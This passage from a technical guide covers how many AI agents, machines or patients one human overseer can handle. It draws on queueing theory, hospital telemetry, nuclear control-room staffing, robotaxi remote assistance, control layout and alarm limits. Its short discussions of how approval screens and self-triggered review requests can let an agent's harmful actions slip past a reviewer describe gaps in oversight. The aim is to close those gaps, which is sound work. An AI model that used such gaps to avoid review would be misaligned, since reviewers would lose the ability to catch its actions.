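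### An approval queue

Suppose each AI agent sends 20 approval requests an hour and each review takes 33.2 seconds, the average found in research on how people review agents' actions. One agent then takes up 664 seconds of every hour, or 18% of the reviewer's time. The reviewer could handle 5.4 agents according to the fan-out formula.

Queueing theory estimates how long the requests will wait. If *λ* is the number of requests per second from all the agents together and *S* is the average review time in seconds, then the utilisation *ρ* and the average wait *W* before a review starts are

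*ρ* = *λS*

*W* = *S* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)

On average, a new request finds *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) others ahead of it, counting the one under review, and each of those takes *S*.

| Agents | Utilisation | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8 s |
| 2 | 37% | 19 s |
| 3 | 55% | 41 s |
| 4 | 74% | 93 s |
| 5 | 92% | 394 s |
| 6 | 111% | keeps growing |

Each agent adds the same amount of work, but the second adds 11 seconds to the average wait and the fifth adds five minutes. A request waits for one average review time at 50% utilisation, 2.3 at 70% and nine at 90%. The wait rises more and more steeply as utilisation increases, with no sudden change at 70%.

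These averages also don't show how often answers come late. With three agents, a request waits an average of 74 seconds for its answer, including the review. If every request had a one-minute deadline, the reviewer would miss about 45% of the deadlines, even though she is idle for almost half of her shift.

### What the queue formula assumes

The formula describes one reviewer who takes requests in the order they arrive. It assumes that requests come at random and independently of one another, and that review times vary widely in a particular pattern (the exponential distribution), with many short reviews and a few long ones. For other patterns, the designer multiplies *W* by

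(1 + *C*²)/2

where *C* is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their average. The exponential pattern has a *C* of 1, which leaves *W* unchanged. If every review took exactly 33.2 seconds, *C* would be 0, and the wait with three agents would halve to 21 seconds. If most requests were trivial but a few took many minutes, *C* might be 2, and the wait would rise to 103 seconds with no change in utilisation. One long investigation delays everything behind it.

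The formula also assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however long the queue gets. This is roughly true when agents carry on with other work while they wait, or when new tasks keep starting. But an agent that stops at each request can't send another until it gets an answer. Suppose it works for about 147 seconds after each answer, which together with a review makes 180 seconds, or 20 requests an hour if it never has to queue. With five such agents, the average wait is only about 37 seconds, not six and a half minutes. However, each agent gets less done, making about 17 requests an hour instead of 20. The designer needs to know which kind of agent the reviewer will have before relying on the last rows of the table.

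Requests wait longer on average when they arrive in bursts. Suppose the three agents still send 60 requests an hour between them, but always in groups of three, because they all depend on one server and ask for help whenever it fails. Utilisation is still 55%, but the average wait rises from 41 to about 115 seconds. The second and third requests in each group have to wait even if the reviewer was free when the group arrived.

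Busy periods have a similar effect. If three agents send all of their requests in the first half of each hour, the reviewer gets 1,992 seconds of work in 1,800 seconds. Her average for the hour looks comfortable, but she falls behind for 30 minutes and then has little to do. The designer should therefore calculate utilisation for the busiest ten or fifteen minutes as well as for the shift.

### How well the formulas predict

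In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) compared several ways of predicting fan-out with the number of robots people could actually handle. Twelve people guided teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots through a maze. They had eight minutes to collect objects, and they lost any robot still inside at the end. They did best with four to six robots. With more, they collected hardly any more objects and still lost robots.

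Crandall and Cummings then used the times they had measured with each team size to calculate the fan-out each method would have predicted. With the original formula, the predicted fan-out rose almost linearly with the number of robots in the session, and only the measurements from six and eight robots gave a prediction in the right range.

The cause was neglect time, which depended on how busy the operator was. Operators with two robots had time to keep redirecting robots that would have managed alone. Those with eight let the robots work alone and sent them on longer trips. Adding waiting times made the predictions much more consistent, but too low. A method based on the robots' performance predicted that one operator could handle three robots when it used data from most sessions, and five when it used data from one session. None of the methods consistently gave the right answer.

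A company may make the same error if it tests an approval screen with two agents and calculates from the results that its reviewers can handle eight. The reviewers may also misjudge their own limit. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) describes a later experiment with the maze, in which people with eight vehicles typically sent more than six of them into the maze in the first minute. In the last minute they hurried to get them out, often too late.

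Using averages is part of the problem. Crandall and Cummings predicted performance better with a computer simulation that used the full spread of measured times and how operators chose which robot to help next. Its predictions followed the real trend but were slightly pessimistic, and they became less accurate as the team size moved further from the one measured. A designer with a log of real requests can do something similar by replaying them at the planned number of agents and counting how many answers miss their deadline.

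The formulas also assume the machines are independent. When machines share a cause of failure, as with the agents that depend on one server, the operator can handle fewer than the formulas predict. When they coordinate among themselves, she may handle many more. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes an operator who assigned tactics to a swarm while the vehicles navigated and carried out the tasks themselves. Even then, the demands on the operator were sometimes too high. Dividing the operator's time by 100 would be meaningless here, because one command could set many vehicles moving.

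None of these calculations includes the quality of the decisions, which is their most serious gap for safety-critical controls. In the drone experiment, operators using management by exception had the shortest waits, but they also let the computer destroy targets that headquarters had withdrawn. They made this error more often than operators with either of the other two timelines, but only seven such errors occurred across all the displays in the busier session, too few to establish a difference.

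Speed can be misleading in the same way on an approval screen. If a reviewer with five agents cuts her average review from 33.2 seconds to 10, her utilisation falls from 92% to 28%, and the queue almost disappears. She may have become more skilled or stopped reading the commands. To find out which, the designer has to measure her unsafe approval rate at the same load.

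## Checking the number against hospitals, reactors and remote vehicles

After calculating how many machines or agents one operator can handle, a designer can check the number against jobs in which people already divide their attention this way. Hospitals offer the most direct evidence, because researchers there have measured how response times and patient outcomes change as one person's workload grows.

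### Watching more heart monitors

In cardiac telemetry, sensors on a hospital patient send the heart's rhythm to a screen elsewhere, where a technician or nurse watches many patients at once. When the monitor detects an abnormal rhythm, it sounds an alarm, and the watcher must make sure somebody checks on the patient. One watcher may have 16 to 72 patients, depending on the hospital, according to Veeva's online listing for the clinical trial *Effect of monitoring system design on response time to cardiac arrhythmias*.

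Segall, Hobbs and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry*, tested how the number of patients a person monitors affects response time. They assigned 42 telemetry technicians and nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. The screens showed heart rhythms recorded from real patients, and participants documented events and reported them by phone, much as they would at work. The researchers timed how long each participant took to report a simulated patient going into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. The goal was less than 20 seconds.

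Segall and colleagues found that response times rose significantly with the number of patients. Participants with 48 patients missed the 20-second goal significantly more often than those with any smaller number. Participants also got worse at recognising less critical events as the number of patients rose.

The trial does not establish that 40 patients is a safe number. With only eight or nine people at each load, it could easily have failed to detect a moderate rise in missed deadlines between 16 and 40. A designer who counts only late responses can also overlook a gradual slowdown at first. If a watcher's typical response slows from 10 seconds to 14, nearly all of her responses may still beat the deadline, but if it slows further to 18, many will not.

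The researchers assigned the loads at random, so they can be fairly confident that the extra patients caused the slower responses. They can be less sure that the same numbers apply on a ward, because a four-hour session that includes a cardiac arrest is more eventful than most four-hour periods there, and people who know they are in an experiment probably pay closer attention than they would on an ordinary night.

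Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) later simulated dangerous heart rhythms in working hospital units. Responses again became slower as nurses' perceived workload rose. Experience made no difference, which gives designers little reason to expect that senior staff can handle more. The researchers could only partly separate workload from other conditions on the units, so the study supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

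The Cleveland Clinic reduced the load on its monitoring staff by requiring doctors to give a standard reason for putting anyone on telemetry. The number of patients monitored each week then fell by an average of 15.5%, although the hospital had no fewer patients overall, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Off-site cardiac monitoring activates intervention one hour earlier*. Even so, the clinic's central unit monitored 99,048 patients over 13 months and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units, or roughly 1,000 a day, as Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue, saves lives* reports. This dedicated unit, with its screened list of patients, correctly notified the emergency team in only 79% of critical events.

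### One anaesthesiologist, several operations

In many American hospitals, an anaesthesiologist supervises several operations at once while a nurse anaesthetist stays with each patient. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) examined whether patients do worse when the anaesthesiologist has more rooms to cover. It used the records of 578,815 adults who had major surgery, other than heart surgery, at 23 hospitals between 2010 and 2017.

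After adjustment for differences in risk, 5.06% of patients died or had a serious complication when the anaesthesiologist covered one to two operations, compared with 5.75% when the anaesthesiologist covered three to four. This is a relative increase of 14%, and an absolute increase of about seven patients in every thousand.

By the usual statistical standards, a randomised trial would need about 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase this small. Hospital records can include that many patients, but schedulers decided who covered what in these hospitals, so the assignments were not random.

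The researchers reduced this problem with propensity-score matching, which compares patients whose recorded characteristics made them about equally likely to end up in each group. But matching can't account for factors missing from the records. An anaesthesiologist may be covering four rooms because the hospital is short of staff that day, and patients may be suffering because the wards are probably short of staff too. The study could also underestimate the harm if schedulers give the easiest cases to whoever has the most rooms. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, acknowledges in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload* that others need to replicate the result.

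The study also left out operations in which the anaesthesiologist gave the anaesthetic personally, as 2 Minute Medicine notes in *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality*. It compares heavier and lighter supervisory workloads, so it can't show how patient outcomes change when a specialist supervises instead of staying in the room.

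Still, it makes the telemetry trial's result harder to dismiss as a laboratory effect. It also shows why people at a workplace may not notice that one person has too much to do. A hospital with 1,000 such operations a year would have about 58 bad outcomes instead of 51, and its total could easily vary by seven from year to year.

### Three operators for twelve reactors

NuScale Power, an American company, designs small nuclear reactors called modules. In its largest planned plant, operators would run twelve modules from one control room. An earlier staffing plan had six operators. At a meeting of the advisory committee of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, one member said that many members had been confused about which of the six operators did what.

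NRC's *Safety Evaluation for NuScale Topical Report* records that in June 2020 NuScale asked the regulator to accept a minimum of three licensed operators (one reactor operator and two senior reactor operators) and no shift technical advisor. The shift technical advisor is an engineer who helps the crew assess an accident. The post dates from the aftermath of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the regulator had previously supported keeping it.

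NuScale gave three reasons for leaving it out, according to a paper that NRC staff sent to the commissioners: better control-room interfaces, less reliance on operator actions, and the higher qualifications that supervisors now have. The reduced reliance on operator actions comes mostly from the reactor design. For instance, the water that cools the core circulates because hot water rises, so the crew has no reactor coolant pumps to run. Another company that copied the interfaces could safely copy the staffing only if its machines also required so few operator actions.

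In July 2019 the advisory committee watched a demonstration of a simulator for the twelve-module control room. In April 2021 it concluded that the crew of three was "adequate for safe operation of the plant". The approved version of the plan followed on 2 June 2021, according to NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval*.

The three operators share responsibility for the whole plant rather than taking four of its twelve modules each, so one can concentrate on a module in trouble while the others watch the rest. A single operator with four modules would have nobody to take over the other three. The approval is therefore weak support for giving one person four modules, or four of any other system.

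The number also can't be checked against records of real shifts, because no such plant is running yet. For NuScale's newer US460 design, staff at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, accepted the process for designing the control room before the design itself was complete. The NRC will rely on later inspections and tests to confirm that the operators can keep the plant safe.

### Answering a car's question

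Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has one of the highest published ratios. In February 2026 it had about 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per worker, close to the 48 patients at which the telemetry watchers missed their deadline most often, though the two jobs are very different.

Waymo's workers respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them. When a car's software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request, and the system assigns a worker with the right training. The worker typically answers within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. Requests range from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the question itself before the answer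 arrives.

Driverless trucks work in a similar way. Aurora (2026) told Senator Edward Markey, who had written to seven companies about their remote workers, that its specialists cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. They can only give information or advice, which the truck's software follows if and when it can do so safely. At May Mobility, workers suggest manoeuvres or approve ones that the vehicle proposes when these may fall outside its pre-approved behaviour. The vehicle's requests for approval are very similar to those from an AI agent.

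A remote driver has to watch one car continuously, so she can't serve others at the same time, and she sees the road with a delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about four metres in that time.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained worker move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Any figure for vehicles per operator is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which of the two jobs the operator does.

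The ratio of 43 is rough even for answering questions, because some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any moment and the 70 workers include a team that deals with collisions and other emergencies. Waymo keeps its exact ratios confidential. China long required a much lower ratio, about three vehicles per remote operator, but has since relaxed this rule, according to the website Human Progress.

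The ratio of 70 workers to 3,000 cars can't prove that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, though Human Progress also argues that it does. Waymo provides about 400,000 trips a week, and 70 workers on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, so each worker-hour covers about 34 trips. If an answer takes ten seconds, a worker who is busy 70% of the time can give 252 answers an hour, or about seven per trip. Waymo's cars may need far less help than this, but the only way to know is to see how often they send requests. Markey's office reports that all seven companies refused to disclose this.

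### When one person can serve many machines

High ratios depend first on what a machine does when nobody answers. If an Aurora specialist does not respond, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. A car from Motional, another of the seven companies, stops or stays in a safe position if it loses its connection. A patient in ventricular fibrillation can't reach a safe state alone, so 20 seconds matters much more in telemetry than in remote assistance. A patient under anaesthesia can't either, but the nurse in the room can act until the anaesthesiologist arrives.

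Stopping can cause harm. A car that waits in the middle of a junction may block an ambulance. An AI agent that pauses halfway through moving records between databases may leave both incomplete. Its designer should have it ask before it starts the move, when waiting does little harm.

A safe stop also protects only against late answers, not wrong ones. The companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a vehicle's own checks can fail to catch a human error. A company therefore can't treat remote workers' answers as harmless advice when it decides how many vehicles to give each worker.

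Requests must also be rare, and they must not all come at once. Motional made one kind of request much less common by improving its cars. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 only about 6% did, after the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. (These are shares of all interactions, so they do not reveal how far the total fell.)

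Even if requests for help become rarer on average, they can still come in bursts. Suppose a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights, and 1,000 of Waymo's 3,000 cars ask for help at the same moment. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 workers would need about seven minutes to answer them all, even if all 70 are free and qualified. An earthquake or a grid failure could similarly affect all the nuclear modules on one site at once. NuScale's crew of three is plausible only if the modules do not all need quick action when that happens.

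Zoox, another robotaxi company, limits this risk by monitoring how busy its remote workers are and, if necessary, bringing in more staff, moving work to another centre or reducing the number of available robotaxis. The fan-out formulas treat the number of machines as fixed for a shift, but a company that can withdraw some of them doesn't have to staff every hour as if it were the busiest. Someone who supervises AI agents could similarly delay new tasks while requests are piling up. Limiting demand this way works only when it builds up gradually, because taking cars out of service doesn't help those already waiting at dark traffic lights.

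The operator also needs time to work out what is going on. Waymo's workers usually know nothing about a car's situation before it requests help. They can still answer in seconds because most questions are narrow and the car keeps itself safe in the meantime. A Motional car stops and sends a description of the situation with a proposed plan, which the worker can approve or replace. A reviewer who receives a request from an AI agent may have to work out much more, including what the user asked for and what the agent has already changed. If this takes five minutes, a ratio based on ten-second answers does not apply.

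Because the car requests help itself, nobody has to notice that it needs help, which avoids the kind of delay that accounted for most of the waiting time with the four-drone operators. But a car that misjudges a situation without detecting any uncertainty will not send a request, and no remote worker at Waymo is watching for such errors. An AI agent that requests approval only when its own software classifies an action as risky creates the same risk. Its reviewer may answer every request quickly and correctly but never see the agent's most harmful actions.

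Tiredness also affects the number. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, plus lunch. Neither company gives evidence that its schedule is better. The telemetry trial lasted four hours, so even its results for 16 patients do not show how well a watcher performs at the end of a night shift.

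## Arranging the controls so that the right one is used

An operator with time to spare can still reach for the wrong control. When military pilots did this in the 1940s, people called it pilot error. Psychologists at the US Army's Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio began to study the controls as well.

### Wheels, flaps and 460 errors

In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed 460 errors that pilots had made in operating aircraft controls. They collected the errors through interviews and written reports, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022). Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), a companion report on 270 errors in reading instruments, quotes the kind of question they used, which asked the person to describe one error in detail. Fitts and Jones concluded that "pilot error" often reflected a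 gap between how other people assumed pilots worked and how they actually worked.

Reports like these show what kinds of error people make, but not how often. Nobody counted the times pilots used the same controls correctly, and pilots who made the worst errors may not have survived to be interviewed. The classification has still lasted fairly well. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) compares errors in flying, driving and using computers, using adapted versions of the original questions. The categories for control errors carried over better than those for misread instruments, and the control errors of drivers and computer users were very similar.

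The best-known example of confused controls comes from Alphonse Chapanis, who joined the laboratory in 1942 as its first psychologist. Many B-17 bombers were crashing on landing. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Chapanis noticed that the flap and landing gear switches were identical and side by side. A pilot who meant to raise the flaps could therefore raise the wheels instead. This error is a slip, so telling pilots to be careful was unlikely to prevent it.

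Chapanis also looked at the C-47, a transport aircraft whose landing-gear and flap controls were arranged differently and did not lead to the same confusion. His remedy was to put a small wheel on the landing-gear control and a wedge on the flap control so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. The Mobility Forum notes that conventional aircraft still have such controls. Comparing two aircraft is weaker evidence than an experiment, since a bomber and a transport differ in many other ways. But the explanation is hard to doubt when two identical switches sit next to each other, and the remedy costs very little.

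### When the rules of arrangement conflict

A designer usually considers four things when placing a control: how important it is, how often the operator uses it, where it comes in a sequence of actions, and which system it belongs to. These criteria often conflict. Suppose an operator acknowledges routine messages 40 times a shift and opens the emergency cooling valve twice a year. Based on frequency, the acknowledge button belongs in the middle of the console and the valve control at the edge, but based on importance, they should swap places. Based on sequence, the valve control belongs beside the temperature trend, which the operator reads just before opening the valve. Based on function, it belongs with the controls for the reactor's other valves, most of which the operator won't touch in an emergency.

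The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, which the agency uses to assess control rooms, give an order of priority for arranging controls and displays. The designer first groups those that serve the same task, considering emergency procedures as well as normal ones. For example, the control for a cooling valve belongs beside the temperature trend display. Within that constraint, the designer groups them by system. Importance and frequency of use come third, and anything that is neither important nor often used goes on a side panel.

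Grouping controls by task works best for tasks the designer foresaw. In an unfamiliar fault, the operator has to reason about how the plant is connected, and a layout that follows the plant's systems makes this easier. This is a good reason to keep function as the second criterion for grouping.

The guidelines don't specify whether importance or frequency of use should decide if the valve or the acknowledge button gets the best position. For a safety-critical control, importance is probably the better criterion. The operator will soon learn the position of a button she presses 40 times a shift, anywhere within reach, but she gets almost no practice at finding the valve.

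### Telling controls apart

Designers use the word "coding" for any feature that distinguishes one control from another. NRC compares several kinds, each with its own weakness.

| Code | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Place** | Works without looking, even in the dark | Takes up space |
| **Shape** | Works by sight and touch | Can make a control awkward to use, and gloves may hide it |
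| **Size** | Works by sight and touch | Allows only about three sizes |
| **Label** | Needs almost no training | The operator has to look at it |
| **Colour** | Easy to see at a glance | Needs light, and allows only a few categories |

A knob's shape should resemble what it controls, as the wheel and wedge do, and the operator should recognise it however she grips it. The knob must also fit only its own lever. If a mechanic swapped the wheel and the wedge, pilots would be worse off than with two identical knobs, because they would trust what they felt. Knobs distinguished by size should differ by at least 12.7 millimetres in diameter.

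Labels and colours both depend on sight, so smoke or a failed lamp can hide both at once. Some operators also can't tell red from green. It is safer to combine a code that works by touch with one that works by sight.

An operator can't feel the shape or size of a button on a touchscreen, so shape and size coding work only while she is looking. Position still helps her find a button quickly, as long as the software doesn't move it.

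### Matching each control to its display

A control can be easy to recognise and still affect something other than what the operator expects. The standard example is a kitchen stove with four burners in a square and four knobs in a row. There are 24 ways to connect them, and the cook cannot tell from the layout which knob controls the back-left burner.

Chapanis and L. E. Lindenbaum compared four arrangements of stove controls in 1959. In such experiments, according to course slides from King Saud University, researchers ask people to turn on particular burners using different arrangements and count the errors. A 1979 study ranked the arrangements in a similar order, so the ranking is less likely to be peculiar to one group of people.

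*Control-Display Relationships on the Four-Burner Range* reports a follow-up survey of 222 people and a check of 49 models on sale to see how much stoves varied. The survey found at least four common expectations about which knob controls which burner, and none of them predominated. A row of knobs below a square of burners therefore has no natural order. A better solution is to stagger the burners so that each one lines up with its own knob.

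A designer can test the connections on a control panel in much the same way. In *Tests of Ten Control-Display Linkages*, Chapanis and Mankin (1981) compared ten ways of connecting four lights in a square to a column of four buttons on their right. They rewired a single panel for each version, so the panel's appearance could not explain any difference in the results. Each of the 80 men used only one version, for 96 trials in a row, so he could not carry over habits from another.

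For control rooms, the NRC prefers each display directly above its control, where the operator's hand won't cover it. It also accepts two rows of displays above a single row of controls, in reading order and with matching labels. This second layout is nearly the same as the stove's, and the survey suggests that operators would need the labels.

Controls should also move in the direction operators expect. The guidelines list these directions for the United States, such as clockwise for an increase and up for "on". In Britain, a light switch usually goes down for "on", so a company that buys a console from abroad should check which convention it follows.

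### Reaching quickly without hitting the neighbour

Placing two controls close together saves time but makes it easier to hit the wrong one. Fitts, the co-author of the study of pilots, published a formula in 1954 that helps to compare these effects. In one common form, Fitts's law is

*T* = *a* + *b* log₂(*D*/*W* + 1)

Here *T* is the time a person takes to move to a target, *D* is the distance to its centre and *W* is its width. Experimenters measure the constants *a* and *b* for a particular device. A target that is twice as far away takes no longer to reach if it is also twice as wide.

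Suppose the acknowledge button and the cooling-valve button on a touch screen are each 2 cm wide, with *a* = 0.1 seconds and *b* = 0.15 seconds per bit. If the buttons touch, their centres are 2 cm apart, and the operator needs 0.25 seconds to move from one to the other. With a 1 cm gap, she needs 0.30 seconds.

Researchers often take *W* to be the width that catches 96% of touches. If the touches scatter in a bell curve, the other 4% fall equally on either side. With no gap, about 2% of the touches meant for "acknowledge" would land on the valve button. At 40 touches a shift, the operator would open the valve by accident nearly once a shift. With the 1 cm gap, a touch would have to stray 2 cm from the centre of the acknowledge button to reach the valve button, which would happen about once in 56,000 touches, or once in 1,400 shifts. The gap slows the operator by a twentieth of a second.

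The second figure is too optimistic. Real touches probably miss by a wide margin more often than a bell curve predicts, and a sleeve can brush the screen. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that people make more errors when they respond faster, and some devices encourage fast but imprecise movements. If haste made the scatter 50% wider, the chance would rise from 1 in 56,000 to about 1 in 340 for each touch. A gap of any size also won't help an operator who mistakes the valve button for the acknowledge button.

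Moving the valve button 30 cm away would raise the reaching time to 0.70 seconds, a small part of the 30 seconds she has to act. The delay could be much longer if she has to search for the button or leave her seat, which Fitts's law doesn't account for. A safety-critical control should therefore be well away from frequently used ones but still in view.

For physical controls, the NRC gives minimum gaps of 13 millimetres between pushbuttons, 19 between toggle switches and 25 between rotary selectors, and warns that most control rooms need more. It also calls for controls to be at least 76 millimetres from the front edge of the console, because someone might lean on them if they were closer. Covers and confirmation steps can add protection.

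### After Three Mile Island

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, 40 to 50 displays were registering some form of disorder, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011). Besides the number of alarms, the arrangement of the displays was a problem because each showed a separate measurement, and the operator had to combine dozens of them to work out what was wrong.

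One remedy is a display that combines several measurements by drawing them as spokes of a wheel, scaled so that normal conditions always produce a regular polygon. A fault distorts the polygon, and different faults can distort it in recognisably different ways. The operator still has to know the patterns, so the display helps less with a fault nobody has seen before. Where such a display isn't possible, the NRC advises showing together any pages the operator must compare, so that she doesn't have to remember one while looking at the other.

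The accident also changed how the United States regulates control rooms. According to HFES, the professional society for human factors, the regulator has since developed rules to make sure that plant designers consider the people who run the plant. Much of the current advice on panel layout comes from the first edition of the control-room guidelines, published in 1981.

The advice on grouping is to leave a space between two groups of controls at least as wide as a typical control in the group, so that the boundary is obvious, and to place no more than five similar components in a row without a break. Emergency controls should be marked in a style used for nothing else in the room.

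The guidelines call for the same arrangement wherever a set of controls recurs, including in the training simulator, and they rule out mirror images. Suppose two identical reactors have symmetrical panels on either side of a central desk, so that the cooling valve is at the left end of one panel and the right end of the other. An operator who has learned to reach left will reach for the wrong control on the second panel, most likely when she is in a hurry.

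Reviewers use these criteria but can accept a design that departs from them. The criteria come from the third revision, published in 2020. The latest revision, by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026), adds a section on how displays, controls and procedures work together. It lists no substantive changes to the sections on physical controls and workstations, and only minor updates to those on user interfaces and on-screen controls.

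### From panels to approval screens

A switch on a panel usually does one thing, but NRC points out that the same button on a screen can do different things depending on which page is open and what state the plant is in. An approval screen is an extreme case, because the same Yes button may run a test for one request and delete a database for the next.

The comparison of pilots, drivers and computer users gives some reason to expect familiar kinds of control error on an approval screen. But it tested how well the error categories fit, not whether any layout prevents errors. The recommendations below are inferences, some stronger than others, from findings and guidance on cockpits and control rooms.

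**Identical dialogs.** If a harmless request and a dangerous one appear in the same box with the same two buttons, they resemble the B-17's switches, except that they are close together in time instead of space. An operator who has just approved nine test runs can easily press Yes on a tenth request that isn't a test run. The inference is fairly strong because NRC's guidance on computer-based controls already covers choosing between similar commands. It describes slips in which ambiguous cues lead a person to perform a well-practised action in the wrong situation. It advises making the options look different and separating those that people might confuse, on different screens if necessary.

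An approval screen could put deletions, payments and other irreversible actions in a separate area. The button could read "Delete 340 files" instead of "Yes", since a label needs almost no training. Colour alone would be a weak way to mark the difference, for the reasons in the table. The separation also depends on software sorting the requests correctly. If the software puts a dangerous command in the area for harmless ones, the operator may examine it less carefully than if all requests looked the same.

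Software should keep each option at the same number on every prompt, even if that leaves a gap when an option isn't available. Suppose an agent's approval prompt offers 1 for "Yes", 2 for "Yes, and allow similar commands from now on", and 3 for "No", but "No" moves up to 2 when the second option isn't available. An operator who has refused several commands in a row by pressing 2 may press it again when the next prompt has all three options, and so give the agent standing permission by mistake.

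Moving the buttons around could make operators look at the screen instead of approving by reflex. But operators could then no longer identify a button by its position, and a screen offers few other cues. The evidence on physical controls favours fixed positions. A trial could test whether the extra attention would outweigh the extra slips by giving two groups the same requests, with button positions as the only difference.

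The preselected option matters for the same reason, since pressing Enter usually accepts it. An older edition of the NRC guidelines says that a destructive option should always default to "No", as when a print menu offers to delete the file after printing. It also recommends placing keys that can cause data loss away from other keys or protecting them physically.

**Keyboard focus in new windows.** The active window receives what the operator types. NRC recommends that opening a window make it active, which is convenient when the operator opens it herself but dangerous when an agent does. Someone who types 40 words a minute presses more than three keys a second. If she needs 0.6 seconds to notice the new window and stop, about two keystrokes go into it, and one may be the Enter she meant for the shift log.

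This conclusion follows from how keyboards and windows work, so it hardly needs an experiment. How often the problem occurs depends on how much the operator types, and that should be measured. An agent's request should appear without becoming active, and the software should accept an answer only after the operator has selected the request's window. Under the guidelines, a temporary window also should not hide critical information or the place for entering commands in the window that the operator is using.

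If two agents send requests in the same format, the operator may read one and answer the other, or judge a command as though it came from the wrong agent. NRC similarly warns that when designers reuse the same layouts and symbols too much in plant diagrams, operators may search the wrong diagram for the component they want to control. This warning plausibly applies to agents too, but less directly, because a request, unlike a diagram, disappears from the screen once someone answers it.

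Each agent could have a fixed place on the screen and a name that describes its job, such as "plant server, log files" instead of "Agent 2". As with the staggered burners, each request could appear directly below the display it affects, so a request to delete logs would sit under the disk-space gauge. This works for a handful of agents, but with twenty there would be too few good positions and far too few distinguishable colours, so the operator would have to rely on reading the names.

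The screen should also show who is answering each request. If two operators can open the same request at different consoles, one may approve what the other has just refused. For shared controls, the NRC recommends either letting each user see what the others have entered or letting only one console operate the control while the rest display it.

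## Deciding what may interrupt the operator, and in what order

Good placement helps the operator once she knows which control to use, but a signal first has to draw her attention to it. On a busy console, many signals do this at once. Process plants have had this problem for decades, partly because computers made alarms easy to add. Engineers only have to enter a limit on a computerised system, whereas each new alarm on an old panel board needed wiring, a lamp and space, so they often had to give up one alarm to add another.

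### How many alarms are too many

An alarm is a signal that requires a timely response from the operator. The reactor's high-temperature signal is an alarm because she has to open the valve within seconds. A message that a pump has started as planned is not an alarm, even if it flashes and beeps. An AI agent's approval request is an alarm only if a late answer would cause harm.

EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems now in its fourth edition, has long given rough limits for one operator.

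| Situation | Alarms | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal running** | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| | 1 every 2 minutes | Probably too demanding |
| | 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| | Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| **First 10 minutes after an upset** | More than 100 | Excessive |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | Fewer than 10 | Usually manageable |

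IEC 62682, the international standard for alarms in the process industries, is based on the American standard ISA-18.2. Both set a target of about 150 alarms a day for each operator and give about 300 as the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as an alarm flood, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one.

These limits rest on industry experience and expert judgement, including a survey of plants and operators that Bransby and Jenkinson carried out for HSE in the 1990s. They don't come from experiments that found a jump in errors at these alarm rates, and they don't account for how long each alarm takes to handle. If the operator needs three and a half minutes to investigate and resolve an alarm, one every five minutes takes up 70% of her time, which is already the usual ceiling on utilisation. If she needs only 20 seconds, one a minute takes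 up a third of her time. A plant should therefore measure how long its operators take to handle alarms before relying on the table.

### Two seconds for each alarm

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The operators spent about five hours trying to bring the plant back under control. HSE's short case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, says they should have shut the unit down. The control system showed that a control valve was open when it was shut. Liquid eventually overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, and 26 people suffered minor injuries.

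In its full 1997 investigation report, HSE counted 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. Even if the two operators had divided the alarms perfectly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and respond. Each would have faced about 130 alarms in ten minutes, and ten in that time already count as a flood.

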